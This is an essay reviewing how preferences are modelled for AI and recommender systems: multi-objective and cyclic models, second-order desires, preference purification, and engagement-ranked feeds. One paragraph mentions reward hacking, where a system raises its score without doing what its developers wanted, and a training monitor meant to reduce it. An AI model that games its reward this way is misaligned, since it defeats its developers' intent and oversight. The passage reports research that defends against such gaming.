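Datasets for training chatbots usually combine the answers of many raters, so they are poorly suited to finding conflicts within one person.

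### Learning several objectives from comparisons

Recent methods for learning several objectives differ mainly in the input they require from people. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) requires none beyond the votes already cast on Reddit, a website of discussion forums. Its model predicts which of two comments got more net votes. It uses nine attributes of style, such as humour and politeness, and ten general values, such as security and tradition, and learns how much weight to give each one in each context. For example, long answers count in a comment's favour in a forum for historians, and sarcasm does in a forum for stories of petty revenge.

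The researchers trained the models on comments from 2022 and also tested them on comments from January 2023. The table gives the models' average accuracy over 45 forums; guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Comments from the training period | Later comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| With information about time added | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette, with 19 attributes | 84.9% | 69.3% |

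PrefPalette beat the plain model by 4 percentage points, but 2.8 of those came from information about time and about 1.2 from the attributes. The paper's headline improvement of 46.6% is over GPT-4o, a general chatbot that the researchers prompted directly and that scored only 57.9%.

This modestly supports the context-dependent view, but only at the level of communities. Historians and fans of revenge stories are mostly different people, so the weights could differ between forums because the voters differ, rather than because individual voters change their weights. PrefPalette also combines the attributes into one number for each comment in a given forum, so it is consistent with scalar utility once the context is fixed.

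In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) learn a separate reward for each objective, but they tell the evaluator which weights to use. For example, an evaluator might have to say which of two drives is better if safety counts for 70% and speed for 30%. Software trained this way performed about as well as software that had access to the true rewards, and better on an energy-management task and a motorway-driving task. This is a good engineering result, but we can learn little from it about how people trade off safety and speed, because the method supplies the weights instead of discovering them.

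Drago and colleagues, whose method accepts "incomparable" as an answer, don't give the evaluator any weights. They extend the Bradley-Terry formula to four answers, each with its own strength. With two objectives, let d1 and d2 be the first option's advantage on each:

- first is better: (d1 + d2)/2
- second is better: −(d1 + d2)/2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: β + γ × |d1 − d2|/√2

The probability of each answer is e to the power of its strength, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four. α and β represent how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ represents how sensitive they are to conflict. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, for example:

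| Advantages of the first option | Most likely answer | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2) | First is better | 66% |
| (0, 0) | Equally good | 48% |
| (2, −2) | Incomparable | 47% |
| (10, −10) | Incomparable | Over 99% |

A Bradley-Terry model with equal weights would predict a 50% chance of either choice for each of the last three rows. Drago's model distinguishes someone who finds two lunches equally good from someone who is torn between them, and predicts that people will be most torn when the differences are large and opposed. Someone with a single utility could also decline to choose. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) includes a model in which a person can't tell options with similar utilities apart. But in that model, hesitation should be greatest when options are close in utility, regardless of how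 else they differ, so researchers could in principle distinguish the two explanations.

### Models that allow cycles

The third design drops the requirement of a ranking altogether. The general preference model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), gives each option several coordinates instead of one score. In the simplest version, an option has two coordinates, and the strength of the preference for a over b is:

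s(a, b) = a1 × b2 − a2 × b1

Swapping a and b only flips the sign of s(a, b), so the model never prefers both a to b and b to a. If x, y and z are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, then s(x, y), s(y, z) and s(z, x) are all 0.87, which the Bradley-Terry curve turns into a probability of 70%. The model can therefore reproduce the cycle, while a single score could only predict 50%.

The researchers' model predicted circular preferences better than a model with single scores on datasets they had built to contain cycles. We would expect this, since a model with single scores must get at least one choice in every cycle wrong. The test shows that the new model can learn cycles, but not how often people's preferences contain them.

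Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, divide a set of preferences into a transitive part, which gives a ranking, and a circular part. They look for the smallest number of cycles that explains the data. Suppose the strengths are 1 for x over y, 1 for y over z and 0.4 for z over x. The circular part is their average, 0.8 in each comparison. Subtracting this leaves a ranking in which x is ahead of y by 0.2, y is ahead of z by 0.2, and x is ahead of z by 0.4. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* makes a similar division to train language models. This compromise is useful because a person who is mostly consistent keeps a ranking, and the circular part measures how far they depart from it.

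When a preference model contains cycles, there may be no best option for software to choose. One solution treats the choice as a game between two players who each propose an option, and looks for a random mixture that no single option beats more than half the time. For the cycle of x, y and z, the mixture is a third of each. Among chatbot users with different tastes, this gives everyone's preferences a share of the responses, but for one person with circular preferences about lunch, it means choosing at random every day, which may not be what they want.

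Developers have also begun to use such models in training. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a monitor that changes the weights on the model's dimensions during training, so a system that exploits one dimension gains less from it. This is meant to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a system finds ways to raise its score without doing what its developers wanted. The benefit doesn't depend on whether people have several objectives.

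### What the extra objectives cost

A more flexible model has more to learn. If we know nothing about 100 meals except how people compare them, a model with one score per meal has to estimate 99 differences. A model with two objectives has about twice as many, and a model with a separate probability for every pair has to estimate 4,950 probabilities. Real models have fewer quantities to estimate because they generalise from features such as ingredients. Benavoli and Azzimonti still warn that models of pairs need a great deal of data to learn regularities such as transitivity, which is built into a model with single scores.

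With too little data, a flexible model learns people's mistakes. A model of pairs fitted to one answer per pair would treat cycles caused by random picking as real preferences, while a model with a single score per option would average them out. Researchers can check for such *overfitting* by testing a model on answers it hasn't seen. In PrefPalette, accuracy on a forum about a video game was 73.5% with the ten values alone and 72.9% with all 19 attributes. Overfitting could have caused this drop, but it is small enough to be chance.

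With separate scores, someone also has to choose the weights. Hayes and colleagues note that doubling the weight on a power station's output doesn't double the output, so even engineers find it hard to predict what a set of weights will do. They recommend working out a range of good policies first and letting the people responsible choose between the results. Wang's method uses target levels instead, which are easier to understand, but someone still has to set them. Asking people for weights directly is risky because their answers depend on the range of options and the analyst's wording, as Smith and Dyer illustrate with an imaginary decision maker.

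The objectives usually come from the designer. Drago and colleagues assume that the engineer knows how many there are. Finding the smallest number that fits a set of rankings and gaps is *NP-hard*, so no known method does it quickly in every case. In their model, training with two or more objectives can also settle on a set of scores that isn't the best one, and no formula that behaves sensibly can rule this out.

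Li and colleagues chose their 19 attributes from existing theories. They trained the model to recognise each attribute using comments that a large language model had rewritten to be, for example, more or less humorous. They haven't checked the resulting scores directly against human judgements. A high weight on "stimulation" therefore means that comments that are stimulating by the language model's standard tend to get votes, not necessarily that voters are looking for stimulation.

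Inferring the objectives from choices instead of specifying them in advance doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a man's lunch choices fit 0.6 × taste + 0.4 × health. They fit 0.5 × (taste + health) + 0.1 × (taste − health) equally well. In the second formula, his objectives are the sum of taste and health and the difference between them. Both formulas give every lunch the same total, so no number of choices could show which pair of objectives he has. Researchers would need other evidence, such as whether hunger changes the influence of taste but not of health.

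A direct test of whether one person has several objectives would combine these precautions. Researchers would ask the same person for hundreds of comparisons, some when hungry, some in company and some in a hurry, and accept "I can't compare them" as an answer. They would fit a single score and a multi-objective model to half the answers and see which better predicted the rest. They should test both a single score that stays fixed and one that can change with the situation. Without the second, the multi-objective model might predict better only because the person's preferences change with the situation, as when hunger makes them want food more.

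## Which attitude should count when they conflict

Suppose hundreds of comparisons showed that the man who is trying to eat less meat values taste and health separately. An app that orders his lunch would still need a weight for each. Say a burger scores 8 for taste and 2 for health, and lentil stew scores 5 and 7. The burger wins if taste gets more than 62.5% of the weight. His hurried choices imply a weight of 80% for taste, and the choices he makes after some thought imply 40%. A multi-objective model can record both weights, but someone has to decide which the app should use. Averaging them gives 60%, so the app would order the stew, but that also involves a decision to count hurried and considered choices equally.

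Which attitude should count may depend on the purpose. What would be best for the man, what he morally ought to do, and what an app should order for him are separate questions, and an argument about one may not apply to the others.

### Desires about desires

One reason to favour considered attitudes is that people often take sides between their own conflicting desires. The smoker wants a cigarette and also wants to stop. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that she can also want her wish to stop to be the one she acts on. He called this a *second-order volition*, which is more than a desire to have a desire. A doctor might want to feel a craving for a drug in order to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it.

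Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that Frankfurt called someone with no second-order volitions a *wanton*. An unwilling addict and a wanton addict may have the same cravings and take the same drug. The unwilling addict struggles against the craving and loses, whereas the wanton addict doesn't care which desire they act on.

Researchers rarely measure which attitude a person endorses. When a smoker answers a questionnaire about whether she likes cigarettes, she evaluates cigarettes, not her attitude toward them, so her explicit attitude isn't automatically the one she endorses. To find out, researchers would have to ask whether she wants her liking for cigarettes to affect what she does.

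Frankfurt wanted to explain free will. According to Pomona College's notes on his paper, he thought a person exercises it by bringing her will into line with her second-order volitions. It takes a further argument to show that doing so makes her life go better. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are just desires, and that being about other desires gives them no special authority. They can also come from prejudice. A gay man brought up to think homosexuality sinful may want never to act on his attraction to men, but it doesn't follow that acting on it would be bad for him.

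### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, although he has grown up believing that this wrongs Jim's owner. He feels so guilty that he sets off to turn Jim in. When he meets two men hunting for runaways, he lies to protect Jim, and then feels bad because he believes he has done wrong.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes Huck's choice about whether to hand Jim over as a contest between sympathy and a "bad morality", meaning one whose principles Bennett deeply disapproves of. Huck explicitly judged that he should hand Jim over, and he presumably had a second-order volition to act on that judgment. His sympathy was better than both.

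This doesn't mean sympathy should always win. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) quotes Bennett's remark that sympathy can also conflict with good moralities. A nurse who can't bear to hurt a child might skip a vaccination.

Philosophers also disagree about whether Huck deserves praise. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) argues against James Montmarquet's view that Huck deserves none because he didn't believe he ought to help Jim. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck had come to see Jim as a fellow human being, so he was responding to what made helping Jim right even though he couldn't have said so. On her view, an attitude can be a response to good reasons whether or not the person has reflected on it.

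A defender of considered attitudes can reply that Huck's judgment wasn't very well considered, because he had absorbed false beliefs about Black people, and that a better-informed Huck would have sided with his own sympathy. This is plausible, but it changes the standard from what Huck thinks on reflection to what he would think if someone corrected his errors. The new standard doesn't always favour quick reactions. If someone sincerely believes that Black and White people are equal but reacts more warmly to White faces, better information would support the explicit attitude.

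### Preferences corrected for error

Some economists apply the same idea to welfare. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", judge people's decisions against those they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, but accept that it works in some cases. If two energy companies sell the same product, a customer who pays more because the tariffs are confusing has made a mistake.

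In other cases, it isn't clear which choice is the mistake. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for, and the median price was $7.12. Other students, who chose between receiving a mug and receiving money, valued it at $3.12. The way the researchers asked the question seems a poor reason to value a mug twice as highly, but we still don't know whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

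One proposal is to trust only choices that people make after deliberating. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, illustrates it with Norah, who picks an apple when choosing in advance but a less healthy snack when she is about to eat. If evidence showed that people choose impulsively just before eating and think more carefully in advance, most versions of the proposal would conclude that the apple is better for her. But choosing early doesn't guarantee a calm choice. In the experiment behind this example, workers chose snacks for the following week, and they picked unhealthy ones more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. A hungry worker may be giving in to a passing urge, or may have a better idea of how hungry he will be next week.

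Infante and colleagues' main objection is that there may be no correct preference to find. They imagine Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would improve his health. If this still doesn't determine which is better, all things considered, he breaks no rule of reasoning by also taking whichever is more prominent. Removing Joe's limitations would then not reveal a hidden preference.

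They argue that assuming otherwise means imagining an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists give psychological explanations for Joe's mistakes but assume, without explanation, that the inner agent is rational. Theories that divide the mind into a fast system and a slow one don't explain this rationality either. The slow system evolved later and may mainly help the fast one with difficult problems. If so, it may have no complete set of preferences of its own.

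A famous example shows both the appeal of correcting oneself and its limits. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices:

- a sure $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000

Savage preferred the sure $500,000 in Allais's first problem and a chance at the larger prize in the second, a combination that his own theory of rational choice rules out. He then imagined a draw from 100 numbered tickets and saw that both decisions depended on the same 11 tickets. If one of those came up, he would rather have $500,000 than a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, so he changed his second choice and felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but he could also have restored consistency by changing his first choice.

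*The econ within or the econ above* replies that we can make sense of purified preferences without an inner agent. It relies on *structural rationality*, or whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how the person reasons. This seems a good answer to the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't obviously help with Savage, whose preferences would have fitted together either way.

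Inconsistency alone is also weak evidence of a mistake. A London School of Economics blog post argues that desires for health or tastiness are vague, so there may be several permissible ways to trade them off, and a person may use different ones on different days. *Consistencies as meta preferences*, a forum post about AI alignment, considers someone who wants a certain amount of company in an average week. She accepts some invitations and refuses others, which could look like a mistake. But if an adviser got her to accept every invitation, she would have more company than she wants.

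Correcting a preference therefore makes sense when there is specific evidence of an error, such as a false belief. A doctor who has to decide for a patient may also need to resolve inconsistencies in the patient's answers. Infante and colleagues don't object to this, as long as the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really prefers.

### Whether a quick reaction is a preference at all

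If implicit attitudes aren't preferences, there may be nothing to weigh against the considered judgment. In 2008, the philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the term *alief* for a habitual reaction that can persist even when a person believes the opposite. Her best-known example is a visitor to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon who knows it is safe but trembles anyway. An alief combines a way of seeing the situation, a feeling and an urge to act. The smoker, for example, might notice the packet, feel a flicker of pleasure and start to reach for it.

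An alief doesn't involve comparing options, so it isn't a preference in the sense used so far. The visitor's fear isn't evidence that the walkway is dangerous, and the smoker's brief pleasure isn't evidence that a cigarette would be good for her overall. These reactions may still matter to their welfare, because fear is unpleasant and resisting an urge takes effort. Gendler describes aliefs as associative and insensitive to reasoning, but Kurdi and Dunham found that implicit attitudes follow people's inferences, which is a difficulty for her account.

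Other philosophers think that such reactions can be part of what a person values. Michael Brownstein argues that they can reflect what someone cares about, even if she would disown them. Huck's sympathy is a good example. Neil Levy takes a middle position, that implicit attitudes respond to some reasons but too patchily to count as beliefs. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use "preference" more broadly, to cover short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, which can all conflict. The smoker's urge is a preference under this definition, but that doesn't determine how much weight it should get.

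On the most dismissive view, implicit attitudes are mere associations between things that have appeared together, not evaluations. If a made-up drug always appears next to pictures of illness, a person may link the two without thinking any less of the drug. It would be absurd to give this link any weight against the person's explicit attitude.

Each of these views could be right about some reactions. A reaction has a better claim to count if it guides the person's choices in many situations, can change in response to reasons, and leaves her with a sense of loss when she overrides it. Researchers can't establish any of this from a single IAT score, so the score alone is a poor reason to overrule what she says.

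### Letting choices decide

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) define welfare directly in terms of choice, without asking which attitude is the real one. Under their criterion, x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim explains that this approach does not try to infer well-being or underlying objectives.

If the man sometimes chooses stew over a burger and sometimes the reverse, neither is better. If he never chooses a cheese sandwich when either is available, both are better than the sandwich. His questionnaire answers and IAT score don't affect this ranking.

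The criterion can also break cycles. Taken alone, the manager's four choices between job applicants would make each applicant better than the next, and the last better than the first. If the manager then sees all four at once and hires the woman with an MBA, the man with a PhD no longer counts as better than her, even though he was chosen over her in a direct comparison, because the manager has now chosen her when he was available. Whichever applicant the manager picks from the four, one link in the cycle disappears.

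Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their criterion doesn't settle every comparison. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how often it does, using only people whose choices were inconsistent:

| Data | People with inconsistent choices | Pairs compared for each person | Pairs with no ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students choosing between payment plans | 54 of 102 | 12 | 20% |
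| Ten years of grocery purchases by people living alone | 1,193 of 1,193 | 7,140 | 0.8% |

These results are encouraging, but the grocery figure is less impressive than it looks. Each option was a month's shopping. Someone who bought an expensive basket one month could usually have afforded a cheap one, but when she bought the cheap one she may not have had the budget for the expensive one, in which case she had no chance to contradict herself. The criterion also produced cycles for 19% of the shoppers, because nobody had observed them choosing from every possible set of options. Bouacida and Martin expect fewer rankings where someone deliberately manipulates how the options look.

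Observing more choices can also remove rankings, because a single exception is enough to remove one. If the man chooses stew 95% of the time, the chance that he never picks the burger is 36% over 20 lunches and 8% over 50. Once he picks it, the criterion would treat him like someone who splits his lunches evenly. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to leave out choices that aren't relevant to welfare, such as those the man makes without noticing the stew on the menu. But deciding whether to leave out his hurried or hungry choices means deciding which attitude counts.

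### Feeds that learn from clicks

Social media companies have to make this decision for millions of people. Most rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent, which treats what people do as a sign of what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest finished it, when the guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

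Their model divides a user into an impulsive side and a considered side. It has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the considered side while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do with the time.
- q is the chance, after each post, that her considered side still wants more.
- p is the chance that a post appeals to her impulsive side, in which case she goes on to the next one automatically.

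On average, her considered side wants to see 1/(1 − q) posts, and each is worth v − W to her. Once it has had enough, her impulsive side keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) posts, each of which costs her W. So:

posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of the visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, she stays away. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9:

| p | Posts per visit | Value of the visit |
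| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

As posts become harder to put down, her engagement nearly doubles, then falls to zero when she quits. The company can't tell from visit lengths alone that anything is wrong. If better posts had raised q to about 0.93 while p stayed at 0, she would also have seen 14 posts per visit, but the visit would have been worth 14 instead of 6.

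Posts that appeal to her impulsive side aren't always bad for her. Suppose the posts that are harder to put down are also better, so that v = 2 + p. A visit is then most valuable when p is 0.68, where it is worth about 14.7. A company that maximised engagement would raise p to 0.95, where she sees about 29 posts and the visit is worth nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the considered side's preferences are the user's actual preferences. Their model shows what goes wrong if that is true, but they don't argue that it is. They also assume that the considered side correctly predicts what a visit will be worth, so nobody in the model keeps visiting a site that makes her worse off on average. Real users may well misjudge this.

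Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with what people say they want. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

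Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24), and left users feeling worse about that side (0.17). Earlier experiments at Twitter found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For politics, then, engagement and users' stated wishes conflicted, though the difference in wishes was small.

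*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a common objection to automated audits, which is that an algorithm may only reflect preferences it has learned from users. Some researchers have responded by studying real users instead. Milli and colleagues also asked users about each tweet, so they could compare the algorithm's choices with what users said they wanted. Someone who defends ranking by engagement could still say that people give respectable answers in surveys and reveal their real interests when they scroll.

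Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by the user's answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. It was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. So asking users what they want doesn't guarantee a fairer feed, because their answers can favour their own group too. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostility fell sharply and users didn't see more from their own side.

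The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. About half of the tweets available for re-ranking came from the engagement algorithm, whereas a company could choose from many more tweets, perhaps including polite ones from the other political side that users would welcome. Saying yes or no to 20 tweets in a row is also very different from the careful reflection that Frankfurt or Savage had in mind.

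### Norms suited to a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for AI systems. They object that people construct preferences from reasons and values, that some values may be incommensurable, and that preferences change and conflict across contexts. A system that learns only which option a person picked does not learn their reasons.

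"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system help negotiate those standards. A system with a narrow task would follow the standards for that task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. A feed might borrow standards from librarians or newspaper editors. A librarian who recommended whatever kept visitors in the building longest would be doing the job badly, even if the visitors kept reading.

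This helps when attitudes conflict, because people can agree on how an assistant should behave without agreeing on which attitude is authentic. If the smoker has asked her shopping assistant to help her quit and then orders cigarettes late at night, a good assistant might remind her of the request and let her decide, without having to judge which attitude reflects her true self.

But someone has to settle the standards, and people may disagree about whether the assistant should remind her once, refuse the order or keep quiet. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that asking communities to work out such norms puts the burden on them. The results may depend on which groups have the institutions to take part and could worsen existing inequalities.

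### The case for keeping preferences

The strongest defence of preferences is that most of the objections apply only to crude versions of the idea, such as treating every click as a preference or assuming that one number per option describes a person. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) defends a version in which only informed preferences count. This rules out choices that rest on false beliefs but leaves the person as the final judge of her own good. If a well-informed hermit prefers to live alone, this view implies that living alone is better for the hermit, even if friendship is on a list of good things.

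Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) argue in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* that defining welfare in advance may violate this respect for individual judgment. They find no consensus on how to infer welfare from inconsistent choices and want theorists to state the values behind their methods. Role-based standards also depend partly on preferences, because the people who negotiate them will partly argue from what they want, and a good assistant has to pay attention to what its user wants. The two approaches fit together fairly well if standards limit how a system may influence someone and her informed preferences guide what it does within those limits.

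Preferences are hardest to defend when a system changes what people want. Kanwal and Tran point out that AI systems help form people's preferences, so a feed could make its users more satisfied by getting them to want what it already shows. That might serve the preferences they had before badly, even though it satisfies their new ones. A defender of preferences can ask which changes a person would have accepted beforehand, with full information. The smoker might welcome an app that gradually reduced her desire for cigarettes but object to one that gave her a taste for vaping, though she might be satisfied with either result afterwards.
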